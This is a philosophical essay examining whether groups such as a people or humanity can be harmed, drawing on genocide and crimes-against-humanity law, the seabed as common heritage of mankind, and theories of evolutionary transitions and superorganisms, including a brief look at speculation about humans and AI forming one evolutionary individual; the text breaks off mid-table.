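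The law is narrower than Lemkin's idea. The Genocide Convention, part of the UN General Assembly's *Prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* (1948), covers five kinds of act committed with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group: killing its members, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly transferring its children to another group.

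An early draft of the *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* also included cultural genocide. In an introductory note to the Convention, Schabas explains that the UN committee responsible for the final text voted to leave it out, but later accepted the transfer of children as an exception. Courts have since read the Convention narrowly, requiring an intention to destroy the group physically. The omission is weak evidence about whether a people can be harmed through its culture, because it resulted from the politics of negotiating a treaty, as an article from the Carnegie Council points out.

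The transfer of children is the act closest to the test case, because nobody has to die and some of the children may grow up richer than they would have at home. But it harms individuals, since parents and children lose each other. So even if the transfer is terrible, that does not by itself show that the group is a victim.

### Are the victims of genocide groups or individuals?

In *Genocide* (2010), the philosopher Larry May denies that destroying a group harms the group itself. He is a nominalist about groups: he thinks a term like "Armenians" doesn't refer to anything beyond individual Armenians. If groups have no reality of their own, he argues, they seem to have no value of their own either, so the harm must lie in how the group's destruction affects individuals.

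May argues that the distinctive harm of genocide is mainly a loss of status. People often hold rights as members of a group, and they lose those rights when the group is destroyed. They also lose part of their identity, though how much this matters varies from person to person and over a lifetime. May concludes that genocide isn't worse than every other international crime, and that when nobody dies, a group's destruction is "harder to see as a great crime". Even so, he would extend the legal definition to cover cultural genocide and ethnic cleansing, which shows that someone who thinks only individuals can be harmed can still want the law to protect cultures.

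The nominalist argument draws a conclusion about value too quickly from a claim about existence. A people's good could depend entirely on its members without being a function of their welfare, just as a court's view can differ from that of most of its judges. May could fairly reply that the valley people, unlike a court, has no procedure for forming views or aims, so there is less reason to think it has a good of its own.

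May's critics think he has overlooked something else. In *Genocide*, a review of the book, Greenawalt (2011) imagines a nuclear attack that kills every member of a group at once. Nobody has time to feel a loss of identity, yet an attack with that aim is surely genocide. Greenawalt also finds it curious that May doesn't discuss an idea prominent when the Convention was drawn up, that genocide deprives humanity of a group's contributions. In another review, Smith (2010), writing on *Genocide*, objects that destroying a group permanently reduces human diversity. The loss of contributions and the loss of diversity could both be impersonal. Smith also doubts that survivors simply move on to their other identities, and points out that Armenians were still traumatized 95 years after the genocide of 1915.

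Card (2003), in *Genocide and Social Death*, gives individual harm a larger role. She thinks the special evil of genocide is social death, the loss of the relationships within and between generations that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. She takes the term from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who applied it to slaves. People born into social death are "natally alienated", cut off from their ancestors' traditions and unable to build on them. Card isn't convinced that physical death is always worse than social death. But she holds that the victims of social death are individuals, and that calling the group a victim is just shorthand.

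The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust did not natally alienate Jews, because the central traditions of Judaism survived. Card replies that natal alienation depends on whether individual Jews could keep up their connection to those traditions. Many survivors had lost their whole family and village, and could know about a way of life without being able to live it. A people can therefore survive an attack that leaves many of its members socially dead.

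In the valley, the people ends, but its members have spouses, friends and a culture they feel at home in, so nobody suffers social death. Card accepts that someone can lose their original religion without social death, as long as they form real ties to a new community. If Card is right that social death is what distinguishes genocide, then the valley case lacks that feature, and our horror at genocide is not evidence that free absorption harms a people.

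In a real genocide, people die, survivors grieve, the hopes the dead had for their descendants go unfulfilled, and the world loses a culture. These losses could explain why genocide is so terrible, so we can't infer from how terrible it is that the people as a group has also suffered a harm of its own.

### Has every individual loss gone?

The valley can provide that evidence only if nobody in it has lost anything, a condition that is hard to meet. Margalit and Raz describe giving up one's culture for another as "painful and slow", and rarely a complete success. Even if everyone in the valley chose freely, a grandmother there may barely be able to talk to her grandchildren.

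Supposing that every member is better off overall isn't enough to test whether an absorbed people suffers a harm of its own. Suppose one member gains 12 from better health care and a warm house, and loses 4 because she can't tell her grandchildren stories. Her welfare has gone up by 8, but our sense that something is lost may be a response to the 4. We have to suppose that no member is worse off in any respect, or at least that we can set all such losses aside when we judge the case.

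What counts as a loss also depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, there may be no loss if everybody feels at least as good as before. On a desire theory, somebody who wanted the people to last may be worse off because it didn't, even if they died without learning that it wouldn't. On an objective list theory that includes belonging to a culture with deep roots, the third generation may lack something good without missing it, such as songs they have never heard. Their contentment therefore doesn't show that they have lost nothing. If we suppose that the lowland culture gives them equally deep roots, we remove part of what made the case seem sad.

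To rule out the other explanations, we must also suppose that the valley's earlier generations did not mind whether their people lasted, and that the lowlanders preserve everything about the valley people that was valuable to the world. The story is now very unlike anything that has happened to a real people. A reader who still thinks that something bad happened to the valley people has some reason to believe in group welfare, though the feeling may be left over from the more realistic versions of the story.

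## Does the law treat humanity as someone who can be wronged?

If a people can be the victim of a crime, perhaps humanity can be too. Crimes against humanity entered international law in 1945, when the Allies included them in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal. The main definition today comes from the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It covers acts such as murder, torture, rape and enslavement when the perpetrator knowingly commits them as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. Unlike genocide, the crime doesn't require an intention to destroy a group. The name suggests that humanity is a victim, and some judges have taken it literally, though the definition doesn't list humanity as a victim.

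### A massacre near Srebrenica

Dražen Erdemović was a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995 his unit went to a farm where buses were bringing unarmed Muslim men who had surrendered after the fall of Srebrenica. Military police took the men off the buses in groups of ten, and Erdemović and other soldiers shot them. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), but said that when he first refused to shoot, he was told to line up with the victims.

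The tribunal's sentencing judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1996), holds that "the concept of humanity as victim" essentially characterizes crimes against humanity. The judges used this idea in two ways. Erdemović had feared for his own life, but they held that his life and a victim's were not fully equivalent, because the crime was directed at humanity as a whole and not only at the victim's physical welfare. They also refused to base his sentence on the usual penalty for murder, since a murder conviction doesn't require proof of an assault on humanity. They sentenced him to ten years in prison.

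According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, appeal judges sent the case back in October 1997 because Erdemović hadn't understood what he was pleading guilty to. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime for the same killings and received five years. The new judges accepted duress as a mitigating factor, so the shorter sentence doesn't show that they had stopped counting humanity as a victim. But in 2000, in Duško Tadić's case, the tribunal's appeal judges held that crimes against humanity are not inherently more serious than war crimes. That would be surprising if every crime against humanity had an additional victim made up of billions of people.

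The ICTY judges also wrote that when someone assaults an individual, humanity comes under attack and "is negated". It's easier to see how a massacre could negate a quality, such as the victims' standing as human beings, than how it could negate the human race. The judges seem to have used "humanity" to mean both the quality and the human race.

### Humanness or humankind?

*A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (Luban, 2004) distinguishes two senses of "humanity" in the phrase "crimes against humanity." If "humanity" means humanness, the phrase identifies the value that the crime violates. The Nuremberg charter supports this reading because it lists crimes against humanity alongside crimes against peace, and peace is a value rather than a victim. If "humanity" means humankind, the phrase identifies who has a stake in the case. When someone punches you, you can sue for damages, but even if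 you settle, the state can prosecute because the attack broke the community's rules. On this reading, humankind has the role that the state has in an ordinary prosecution.

An act can offend against humanity in one sense but not the other. Luban suggests that everyone has an interest in preventing grave environmental destruction, though the value it damages isn't strictly a human one. An especially sadistic murder may degrade its victim's humanity without affecting the interests of the whole human race. Luban thinks that crimes against humanity both degrade their victims' humanity and affect the interests of the whole human race.

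Luban bases his account of humanness on the idea that people are political animals. Unlike tigers, which live alone, or ants, which live entirely for the colony, people are individuals who need groups and are always at some risk from them. Kant called this our "unsociable sociability". We need political organization to control the danger, and crimes against humanity turn that organization against the people it should protect, which Luban calls politics gone cancerous. These crimes also attack people for belonging to a group, and so attack both their individuality and their need to live with others. Luban's account explains why the law concentrates on states and similar bodies, and why it covers what governments do to their own subjects, which the law of war crimes largely ignored before 1945.

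It is harder to explain why humankind has a stake in these crimes. Luban appeals to self-protection. Almost every country contains many groups, and modern states have the records, transport and weapons to kill on a huge scale. Everyone therefore has an interest in a world where people's neighbours don't kill them for belonging to the wrong group. Luban doesn't rely on the more obvious explanation, that these crimes offend everyone's conscience, because hundreds of thousands of fairly ordinary people committed them in the twentieth century, apparently with few qualms. If we told these people that they had violated the general sentiment of humanity, they could reply that humanity consists of people like them.

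That interest isn't equally strong for everyone, since a member of a large majority in a stable country has much less to fear than a member of a small minority. Luban could reply that German Jews and Rwandan Tutsis had lived in their countries for centuries, and that few people can be sure which of their affiliations will become dangerous. But however strong the interest is, it belongs to each person separately. Luban says he uses "humankind" to mean "an aggregate of humans, not a collective entity", so his theory doesn't require humankind to have any welfare of its own.

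The philosopher Hannah Arendt came closer to treating humankind as a single victim. She wrote that the Holocaust was an attack on human diversity, without which the word "humanity" would have no meaning. Luban reads her as arguing that destroying a whole people harms humanity collectively. He objects that she says too little about the value of individuals apart from their groups. Even if Arendt is right that diversity is part of being human, losing some of it could make the world worse without making humankind worse off.

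### Harm or accountability?

Larry May denies that genocide harms the group itself, but he argues that crimes against humanity harm humanity. *The International Harm Principle* (2004) uses this claim to help justify international trials. A state may object that outsiders are interfering in its affairs. May answers with a "security principle", on which a state can lose its right to be left alone if it fails to keep its people safe. A defendant may still object to being imprisoned by foreigners. May replies that because prison seriously threatens liberty, only a correspondingly serious injustice to the international community can justify such imprisonment. He finds that injustice in crimes that target people because of their group, or that are committed on behalf of a state or a similar body.

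Renzo (2010), in *A Criticism of the International Harm Principle*, objects that this doesn't explain why the crimes have to involve groups. If they harm humanity by endangering international peace, other crimes can do that too. A lone assassin who started a war by killing a foreign leader would have harmed humanity in this sense, while soldiers who wiped out a village too remote for anyone else to notice might not have. May can't easily avoid this objection by appealing to a deeper harm to humanity. If his nominalism implies that nothing can harm the Armenian people as a group, presumably nothing can harm humankind either.

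Renzo's (2012) *Crimes Against Humanity and the Limits of International Criminal Law* gives up the idea of harm to humanity and relies on accountability instead. We answer to different people for different things. Renzo's colleagues can call him to account for breaking the department's rules, but not for neglecting his sick parents, for which he answers to his family. The duty not to steal depends on living in a society with a system of property, so thieves answer to their fellow citizens. The duty not to torture or rape doesn't depend on any society, because we owe it to people simply as human beings. Renzo concludes that torturers and rapists answer to all human beings as well as to their fellow citizens.

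A person can be answerable to a group without having harmed it. A lecturer who ignores the rules on marking has to explain himself to his department even if the department is no worse off. Renzo's theory therefore gives humankind a right to demand an explanation even if nothing is good or bad for humankind.

The theory also implies that a single murder or rape that is not part of a wider attack is a crime against humanity, and Renzo accepts this. He excludes lesser human rights violations, such as denying someone paid holidays, by requiring that the crime violate a right people need for a minimally decent life. Even so, a killing outside a pub would fall into the same category as the massacre near Srebrenica. That may be right as a claim about what we owe one another, but defining the category so broadly removes most of what made it useful in 1945, when the problem was governments that murdered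 their own subjects.

People can answer to humanity only if humanity is the kind of thing that can hold them to account. In later work, Luban describes humanity as a moral community that international trials are helping to create. Duff replies in *Crimes Against Humanity and Hostes Generis Humani* (2018) that a moral community is the wrong kind for criminal law, which protects the shared civic life of a political community. He adds that no political community includes all human beings, and suggests that a community of nations might do better.

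States are negotiating a separate treaty on crimes against humanity. The UN's International Law Commission finished a draft in 2019, a preparatory committee met in January 2026, and the General Assembly has scheduled the main conference for 2028 and 2029. The draft's preamble, like the Rome Statute's, includes a warning that these crimes threaten the "well-being of the world". But it is the victims, individually or collectively, who have the right to reparation under the draft, which has no provision for compensating humanity.

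### Mankind as an owner

Humanity has a more definite role in the law of the deep seabed. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the seabed beyond national borders should be the common heritage of mankind, so that rich countries couldn't divide it up among themselves. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) adopted the idea. No state may claim this part of the seabed, and all rights in its minerals are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, which issues exploration contracts and is meant to share any mining profits fairly.

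Other treaties use similar language, but they create weaker institutions or none:

| Treaty | What it says | Who acts for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Exploring and using space is "the province of all mankind" | Nobody |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | The Moon and its resources are "the common heritage of mankind" | Nobody yet; the parties agreed to set up a system once mining becomes feasible |
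| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | Rights in deep-seabed minerals belong to mankind as a whole | The International Seabed Authority |
| High Seas Treaty (2023) | Its principles include the common heritage of humankind, and work on marine genetic resources is for the benefit of all humanity | No trustee; a conference of the parties oversees the treaty |

Fewer than twenty states have joined the Moon Agreement, and none of them is a leading space power. Many more have joined the High Seas Treaty, which entered into force on 17 January 2026, four months after the sixtieth state ratified it.

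The parties to the Law of the Sea Convention also agreed never to amend the basic principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind. They thereby gave up the kind of power that shareholders often have to waive a company's interests by unanimous vote. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted that the Authority could arguably claim compensation if mining damaged the seabed, because it acts on behalf of mankind. If a court accepted such a claim, humanity would be a wronged party in a fairly ordinary legal sense, since the Authority would collect damages on its behalf.

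### What does legal standing show?

A legal right held by humankind wouldn't show that humankind has welfare, because the law gives rights to all sorts of things when convenient. In some countries a creditor can sue a ship itself, which is useful when its owner is abroad. Companies can own property and sign contracts whether or not anything is ever good for them. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed two people to speak for it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN could claim compensation for injuries to its staff, after an assassin killed one of its mediators in Jerusalem. The court said that legal subjects needn't all be alike, and that their nature depends on what the community needs.

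Trusteeship doesn't show that the law treats humanity as someone who can be wronged, either. English law lets trustees hold money for a charitable purpose, such as the advancement of science, and no one supposes that this makes science better off in the way a person can be. The Law of the Sea Convention does refer to benefiting mankind, but largely in terms of sharing profits and the needs of developing countries. We can read all of that as benefiting individual people.

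Treating mankind as the owner may still be useful for thinking about people who don't yet exist. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, a non-binding commitment by governments to take account of those generations' needs and interests. Because of the non-identity problem, people in 2200 may be unable to say that mining the seabed left them worse off. But if the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, the owner in 2200 is the same as the owner today, whoever has been born in the meantime. Like Page's island community, mankind could then be the wronged party even if no individual was worse off. This solves the problem of who holds the right, but it doesn't settle whether losing the minerals is bad for mankind.

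A law that protects humankind when no individual needs protecting would be better evidence, and France may have one. In 2004 it created a category of crimes against the human species, which includes reproductive cloning. Suppose cloning became safe and a cloned child had a happy life. The child would have no complaint, since she wouldn't otherwise exist, and it might be hard to find anyone else who was worse off. French law would still punish the scientist who cloned her, and the name of the crime implies that the species is the victim.

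But lawmakers may have had other reasons. Cloning was unsafe in 2004 and still poses risks to the child, and many of its opponents worried about how parents would treat a copy of themselves. Luban says cloning would be a crime against humanity if we regarded genetic uniqueness as a defining aspect of being human. It would then be a crime against humanness, so the law could be protecting something valuable about people whether or not the species can fare well or badly.

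### Who speaks for humankind?

The Brazilian jurist Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade thought humankind was already a subject of international law. In *International Law for Humankind*, which he first gave as lectures in 2005, he argued that humankind had joined states as a subject without replacing them, and that it includes present and future generations. He relied partly on treaties about space and the seabed and partly on the law of crimes against humanity. He recognized that humankind has little capacity to act for itself, but didn't think this prevented it from having rights. Infants also have rights that only others can exercise for them.

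The comparison works for rights but less well for welfare. Parents can often see that a baby is hungry or in pain, and the baby may later tell them they got it wrong. Nobody can check a decision made for humankind in either of these ways. Cançado Trindade also insisted that humankind consists of real human beings and isn't an abstraction, which suggests he wasn't claiming that it has a good separate from theirs.

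If anyone can claim to speak for humanity, states will do so when it suits them. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in the 1920s that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He feared that a state fighting in humanity's name would treat its enemies as less than human and feel free to do anything to them. Luban takes the warning seriously but thinks it applies more to wars than to trials. The British had wanted to shoot the Nazi leaders without a trial, and at Nuremberg the American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, pointed out that the tribunal's charter was the defendants' only hope.

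Luban also doubts that states can represent humanity, because governments owe it to their citizens to put them first and will defend people elsewhere only when voters think it serves the national interest. He cites a report that after the Rwandan genocide, Pentagon planners treated one American casualty as equivalent to 85,000 dead Rwandans. He therefore thinks a court's authority to try crimes against humanity comes from the interest all individuals share and from the fairness of its procedures, not from the states that set it up.

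The current dispute over seabed mining shows how hard it is to separate humanity's interests from those of states. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention and holds that every country is free to mine the deep seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and within days a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state could lawfully exploit these minerals on its own. In January 2026 the American regulator allowed companies to apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time.

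Both sides can appeal to mankind to support their position. According to the 1980 law, the United States voted in 1970 for the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind, though on the understanding that a later treaty would define what this meant. China, which sponsors more of the Authority's exploration contracts than any other country, condemned the American order as harmful to the interests of the international community.

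## Is humanity becoming a single organism?

Several times in evolution, organisms that lived and reproduced alone have become parts of a larger organism. The cells in your body, for example, descend from single-celled organisms. If people are becoming parts of something larger in the same way, humanity might come to have interests for the same reasons that an animal or a plant does.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea of major evolutionary transitions in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). According to *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, their list includes separate genes joining into chromosomes, single cells giving rise to animals, plants and fungi, and individual animals forming colonies. It ends with the change from primate societies to human ones. But some changes on the list, such as the switch from RNA to DNA, altered how living things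 store information without creating a new kind of individual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) leaves out such changes, including the origin of language, and gives two conditions for a new individual to appear. The parts must depend on one another, so that things that could once reproduce alone can now do so only inside the larger unit. They must also have so little conflict that biologists can treat the whole as one individual that maximizes its own reproductive success.

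| Group | Do members depend on the group to reproduce? | Is there almost no conflict? | Is it a new individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | Yes | No, because 5 to 14 percent of individuals compete to become queens | No |
| Colony of social aphids | No, because queens can breed without their soldiers | Yes | No |
| Clump of slime mould cells | No | No | No |
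| Human society | No | No | No |

West and colleagues say humans meet neither condition. People rely on one another for nearly everything, but if a country broke up, its citizens could still have children. They could also move to another country and have children there, whereas a liver cell can't move to another body.

David Queller and Joan Strassmann treat being an organism as a matter of degree. As *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* describes their account, a thing is more of an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict. By this standard, humanity is probably more of an organism than it was in 1400, when hardly anyone on one side of the Atlantic knew there were people on the other. Making a phone now takes materials and labour from many countries. But some of those countries also point nuclear missiles at one another, and the organs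 of a healthy body have no comparable conflict.

### Why worker bees rarely breed

Honeybee workers are female and have ovaries, but they almost never reproduce. Biologists explain this with Hamilton's rule, which says that natural selection favours helping a relative if *rB* − *C* > 0. Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. You are related by 1/2 to your child, and also to a brother or sister who shares both your parents. An animal with faithful parents therefore passes on as many of its genes by raising a sibling as by raising its own child. West and colleagues point out that insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where parents were faithful for life or reproduced without sex. Selection favours helping even more strongly among the cells of an animal, because they are clones and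 *r* is 1.

Because male bees develop from unfertilized eggs, a worker who has never mated can still have sons. She is related to a son by 1/2 but to a brother by only 1/4, so she would do better to raise her own sons than the queen's.

The other workers prevent this by destroying her eggs. If the queen had mated only once, they would have no genetic reason to do so, because each worker would be more closely related to a sister's son (3/8) than to a son of the queen (1/4). But a honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of the workers are half-sisters, and a worker is related to a half-sister's son by only 1/8. Each worker therefore benefits genetically from destroying the others' eggs and raising the queen's sons instead. According to West and colleagues, this policing is so efficient that selection effectively disfavors workers' attempts to breed.

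Human societies have police too, but they don't stop most people from having children. Two citizens of a large country are usually barely related, so someone who gives up having children for the nation's sake gains almost nothing genetically.

### Competition between groups

In the 1970s the American scientist George Price showed how to separate competition between groups from competition within them. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a plain account of the mathematics. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, then from one generation to the next

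Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*)]

The left-hand side is the change in the population's average for some trait. *Z* is a group's average for the trait and *W* is its members' average fitness, while *z* and *w* are an individual's trait value and fitness. Fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The first term measures whether groups with more of the trait have more offspring per member than other groups. The second, averaged over the groups, measures whether individuals with more of the trait have more offspring than other members of their group.

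Suppose there are two groups of ten, and each individual is either a helper (*z* = 1) or a free-rider (*z* = 0).

| | Helpers | Offspring per helper | Free-riders | Offspring per free-rider | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Group B | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1.8 |

Free-riders have more offspring on average than helpers in both groups. Yet the helpers' overall share rises from 50 percent (10 of 20 individuals) to 52 percent (26 of 50 offspring).

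The overall average is 2.5 offspring, so the groups' relative fitnesses are 3.2 ÷ 2.5 = 1.28 and 1.8 ÷ 2.5 = 0.72. Group A is 0.28 above average in fitness and 0.3 above average in its share of helpers, and group B is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance between groups is 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084. Within group A, the average of *w* times *z* is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and subtracting the product of the two averages, 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.024, gives a covariance of −0.064. The covariance within group B is also −0.064. Adding the average within-group covariance to the covariance between groups gives 0.084 − 0.064 = 0.02, which is the rise of two percentage points.

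Now suppose group A is the only group in the world. Its fitness is then the average fitness, so the first term is zero. Helpers fall from 80 percent to 75 percent (24 of 32 offspring), and there is no competition between groups to offset the decline.

Honeybee colonies have competed with one another for millions of years, and the ones that worked well as a unit left more descendants. Humanity as a whole has not gone through this kind of selection, because there has never been a population of humanities that varied in how well they were coordinated and produced new humanities. *Homo sapiens* did once share the planet with Neanderthals and other human species, but competition among a few species is probably far too little selection to produce anything like a hive.

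Gardner stresses that Price's equation is an identity, which breaks a change into parts but doesn't predict it. *Beyond formal equivalence* adds that a positive first term doesn't prove that selection acts on groups. If fast deer escape wolves whatever herd they belong to, a herd with many fast deer will do well even though the herd itself contributes nothing. Neither point supports the idea that humanity is becoming a single organism, since humanity's first term is zero.

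In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) shows that groups will look as if natural selection designed them for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them. Humanity as a whole is a single group, so without selection within it there would be no selection at all. If humanity ever becomes as unified as a hive, people will probably have to unify it deliberately, through treaties and institutions. A humanity unified this way would have its functions for the same reasons that a hospital does, and would raise the same doubts about whose purposes they are.

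### Are societies turning into superorganisms?

Nations, tribes and firms compete with one another, so selection between groups could in principle turn some of them into superorganisms, which are colonies or societies that function as single organisms. Stearns (2007) asked whether we are "stalled part way" through such a transition. According to *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021), Stearns thought that migration and trade hold it back. Migration makes groups genetically more alike, which leaves less variation between them for selection to act on, and trade makes them depend on one another. Szathmáry concluded that human groups are too short-lived for a purely biological transition.

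Waring and Wood think culture gets around these obstacles. People inherit skills, laws and technology by learning. Groups can stay culturally distinct while their genes mix, because newcomers conform and learn the local language. Culture also changes faster than genes. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, they estimate the speed of change as *h*²*S*/*G*, where *h*² is how faithfully people inherit a trait, *S* is how strongly selection favours it, and *G* is the time between generations. If *h*² and *S* are the same but people pass on a farming technique after one year and a gene after 25, the technique will spread 25 times as fast.

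Waring and Wood think people first evolved the ability to learn from one another, and then genes and culture evolved together, as when dairy farming spread along with the ability to digest milk as an adult. In their view, we have recently entered a third stage, in which culture solves problems before genes can respond. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, but they also make daughters born this way more likely to need one themselves. As people come to rely on hospitals, schools and governments, their survival depends more on their group. Waring and Wood think this transition is far from complete. If it is ever completed, our descendants might belong to "societal 'superorganisms'", according to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which describes the version they published in 2025.

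Waring supports this by asking whether your genes or your country matters more for how your life turns out. For many people, their country surely matters more. But this shows only that they depend on a society, and soldier aphids and slime mould cells also benefit from living in groups without being parts of one individual. The evidence on the other conditions is much less favourable. Almost any healthy adult can reproduce without the group's permission, and even China's one-child policy, one of the harshest attempts by a state to control births, didn't create a class of people who never have children. Conflict within societies ranges from tax evasion to civil war.

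Overlapping membership is also a problem. The psychologist Selin Kesebir, whom Waring and Wood cite, points out that people belong to several groups at once. A nurse might be a Canadian, a Catholic and a trade unionist, and it is hard to say which of these groups would be the organism she was part of. Waring and Wood concede that nobody can easily predict which kind of group will matter most.

Even if they are right, the outcome would be many superorganisms, with humanity as the population in which they compete. We can see this from one of the measures they propose for the transition, which is the share of variation in individual fitness that lies between groups. In the example with helpers and free-riders, the variance in number of offspring is 0.65 overall and 0.49 between the two groups, so the measure is about 0.75. If we count everybody as one group, the measure is zero, however closely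 people cooperate.

### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest another way for people to become parts of something larger. They compare humans and AI to the two microbes whose partnership produced the complex cell. One became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies its energy. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible future in which AI handles information while humans provide energy and reproduction. It calls the idea speculative but says early signs are visible, since AI systems influence whom people date and hire, and people increasingly rely on them to remember and decide things.

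Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI spread across the globe that doesn't reproduce. There would be only one such AI, so although it seems a candidate for uniting humanity, it has the same problem as humanity itself. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts that such a system would mostly fall short of being a full evolutionary individual, though it could change the conditions under which people evolve. He thinks a transition is more plausible if AI systems reproduce and form partnerships with people, or if every child inherits an AI derived from their parents' systems. Families would then consist of people and AI, and natural selection could favour some combinations over others. Businesses might also copy the AI that holds their routines and knowledge into new firms, which would recruit staff to fit it. In each case, the result would be many new individuals competing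 with one another.

A new evolutionary individual also wouldn't necessarily have a mind of its own. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a combination of humans and AI would need further organization to count as a single thinker. So even if people and AI formed a single organism, it might not meet the consciousness requirement.

### Is a thriving colony well off?

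Some groups have clearly become organisms or something very close, so we can ask whether being an organism is enough to have welfare. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who introduced the idea of a superorganism, compared an ant colony to an animal's body. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes a passage in which he could find no purpose in a colony beyond maintaining itself until it could produce similar colonies.

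A honeybee colony reproduces by swarming. The old queen leaves with a large share of the workers, and the rest keep the comb and a young queen. Both halves are weaker afterwards, and many swarms die in their first winter. Swarming is an evolutionary success, but it is much less clear whether it benefits the colony that split, or even which half is that colony. Reproductive success isn't the same as welfare for people either. A sperm donor with fifty children he has never met isn't better off for having them, and many people without children have excellent lives.

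A better argument appeals to function. If drought is bad for a sugar maple because of what the tree's parts are for, then mites that ruin a hive are bad for the colony for the same reason. Natural selection shaped how honeybees divide their work and keep the nest warm, so it is clearer what a colony is for than what a charity is for. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* reports a similar view from Gardner and Alan Grafen, who think a group can have purposes like an organism's when its members have aligned interests and hardly compete. On this view, a honeybee colony has a good of its own if a maple does. But a can opener has a function too, so saying that a colony has a good of its own may only mean that it can work properly or fail to.

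In *Colonies and the Common Weal*, Wiland doubts that a colony could thrive while all its members were unwell. That depends on what "thrive" means. Suppose bees can feel pain, and a mutation makes every worker ache constantly but forage harder. A beekeeper who measured the honey and counted the new swarms would say the colony had never done better. Anyone who agrees accepts that a group can flourish while every member is miserable. Those who think the colony is doing badly probably believe that its welfare consists partly in the welfare of its bees, in which case the beekeeper's figures don't measure the colony's welfare.

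Wiland also asks whether each ant is worse off when its colony is. If so, a colony's success would partly compensate the workers who serve it. He isn't sure, and it's hard to see how that success would compensate an insect that may not know it belongs to a colony.

### What would happen to the parts?

In every known transition, the parts have lost some of their independence. The philosopher Samir Okasha divides this process into stages, which Waring and Wood use in their own account. At first a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Later it is a separate quantity that still rises and falls with that average, and eventually the two no longer move together. Fitness isn't welfare, but the change resembles a move from the reductive view of group welfare to the independent view. By the final stage, evolution can favour something that is good for the whole but disastrous for its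 parts. While you were an embryo, for instance, the cells between your fingers died so that your fingers could separate.

Nobody pities those cells, because they presumably felt nothing, but people would feel what happened to them. Waring and Wood note that the first generations of farmers were less healthy and worse fed than the people before them, yet organized and well-armed farming states spread over most of the world. If farming made these societies more successful but their members worse off, the members had good reason to object. The early farmers did not benefit from the much longer lives of their distant descendants.

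Rainey warns that if selection came to act on humans and AI together, it would not matter which of them had started the partnership, and humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried, and in the Max Planck Institute's account he says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organization. This is some comfort if you care about the whole, but a stable whole can be bad for its parts, as it would be for the aching bees. Humans also have more to lose than mitochondria, which have no friends, plans or opinions.

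## Is humanity the kind of group that can have interests?

Like a firm or a nation, humanity isn't a single organism but might still have interests as a group. What kind of group it is depends on whether "humanity" means everyone now alive, everyone who ever lives, the species *Homo sapiens*, or a historical community with shared knowledge and achievements.

The people now alive form a set in Newman's sense, and births and deaths turn it into a different set several times a second. Nothing can be bad for that set over a century, because it doesn't last that long. The membership of the set of everyone who ever lives never changes, but if earlier generations had burned less coal, different people would have been born and it would have been a different set. The non-identity problem therefore arises for this set as well as for the people in it. The species and the historical community are better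 candidates for having interests, because either could survive the replacement of all its members.

### When would humanity have ended?

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns compares definitions of humanity by asking whether it would be over in several cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and have children but can't rebuild the population. In others, a virus destroys everybody's ability to reason, everyone lives a wretched life under a totalitarian world government, or people upload their minds to computers until no biological humans remain. In the last, which comes from the philosopher Johann Frick, each generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed.

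The table shows whether humanity has ended in each case. The third definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the fourth is Finneron-Burns's own.

| Case | The species | A historical community | Intelligent life from Earth | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One couple survives | No | Nearly | No | Yes |
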